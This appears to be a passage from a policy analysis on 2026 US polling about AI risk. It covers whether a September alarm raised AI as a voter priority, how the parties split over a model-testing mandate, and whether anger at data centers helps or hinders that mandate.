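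### Did the alarm of September 2026 change priorities?

People can believe that AI is extremely dangerous without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven percent of the sample thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

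If the resignations, warnings and AI break-ins of September 2026 changed people's minds, polls from before and after should differ. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best series of results on how much priority people give the issue, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question about harm from March.

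| Question | Before September 2026 | September and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025, 11% in August | 16% in September, 21% in October |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same in March | 53% in September |

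AI rose much more as a priority than as a concern. On Navigator Research's list of priorities, it went from 7% to 11% in eight months, then to 21% in the next two, the largest increase for any issue tested. Support for more regulation grew by only six points over the same ten months. Most people already wanted rules, and the events of September may have persuaded some of them that the government should act quickly.

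Two other polls from late September found high concern about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Neither figure has an earlier one for comparison, so they can't show that concern had risen.

The alarm may not explain the whole increase in priority either. Part of the increase could have come before the warnings, and candidates were running ads about data centers at the same time. AI was still far behind inflation (61%) and jobs (44%) in October, and very few people had named technology in response to Gallup's open-ended question in September.

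In October, 44% of Navigator Research's respondents put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, compared with 35% each for its effects on the economy and on society. This result is more encouraging for a testing mandate than the 2025 message test, in which jobs came first. But the category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so many who chose it may have been thinking of scams.

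A real disaster could have a much larger effect than a warning. Jain compares AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. But an event can only change the priorities of people who hear about it, and most participants in Engagious's August groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident.

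### Would the parties divide over testing?

Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Labow reports a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too quickly.

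Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. According to Axios (2026), Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration, was only 1 point.

The parties disagree less about what the government should do than about how dangerous AI is. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch in the June survey, the same one in which 72% of each party supported required safety tests. After the September alarm, similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. These results don't show whether the alarm changed either party's support for tests, but the parties' wider disagreement about danger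 had evidently not yet led them to disagree about whether to control AI.

Attaching politicians' names to the issue could change that. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey. In Verasight's experiment, naming Sanders also reduced Republican support for transferring AI companies' stock. If Democratic leaders bring a testing mandate to the floor in 2027 and Trump attacks it, many Republican voters may first hear of testing as something Democrats want.

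Opponents of a mandate can also argue that it would make the US fall behind other countries, which appeals more to Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A few weeks of testing would delay AI much less than a pause, but opponents could easily present the two as the same thing in an attack ad.

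Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

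If the parties took opposite sides on testing, the issue could influence more votes in an election, but a mandate could get fewer votes in the Senate, where it will need Republican support. Raising the issue in primaries would partly avoid this problem, because voters could then vote for a candidate who supports testing without having to choose between parties.

### Does anger at data centers help or get in the way?

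The backlash against data centers has reached people who were not reached by warnings about catastrophe. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, thinks it has turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI skeptics. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the past year. Someone who distrusts AI companies because of a data center may also listen to the case for requiring them to test their models. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, told Transformer that the safety movement should "run full speed ahead" toward such people.

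But these people may support a politician who offers something else. A legislator who wants to look tough on AI can promise to stop a data center. That is easier to explain than a testing program and, as the local ballot measures showed, extremely popular. Leicht thinks something similar happened when safety advocates helped interest Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in AI. In his view, the two then proposed an ineffective version of a bad idea, which even its supporters now defend mainly as a way to send a message.

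No poll or experiment described here measured whether interest in data centers reduces interest in testing. Researchers could find out by giving a random half of a sample a message about data centers, then asking everyone which AI law Congress should pass first. Voters can want both a data center law and a testing mandate, but Congress has limited time, and in September the House voted on data centers but not on AI safety.
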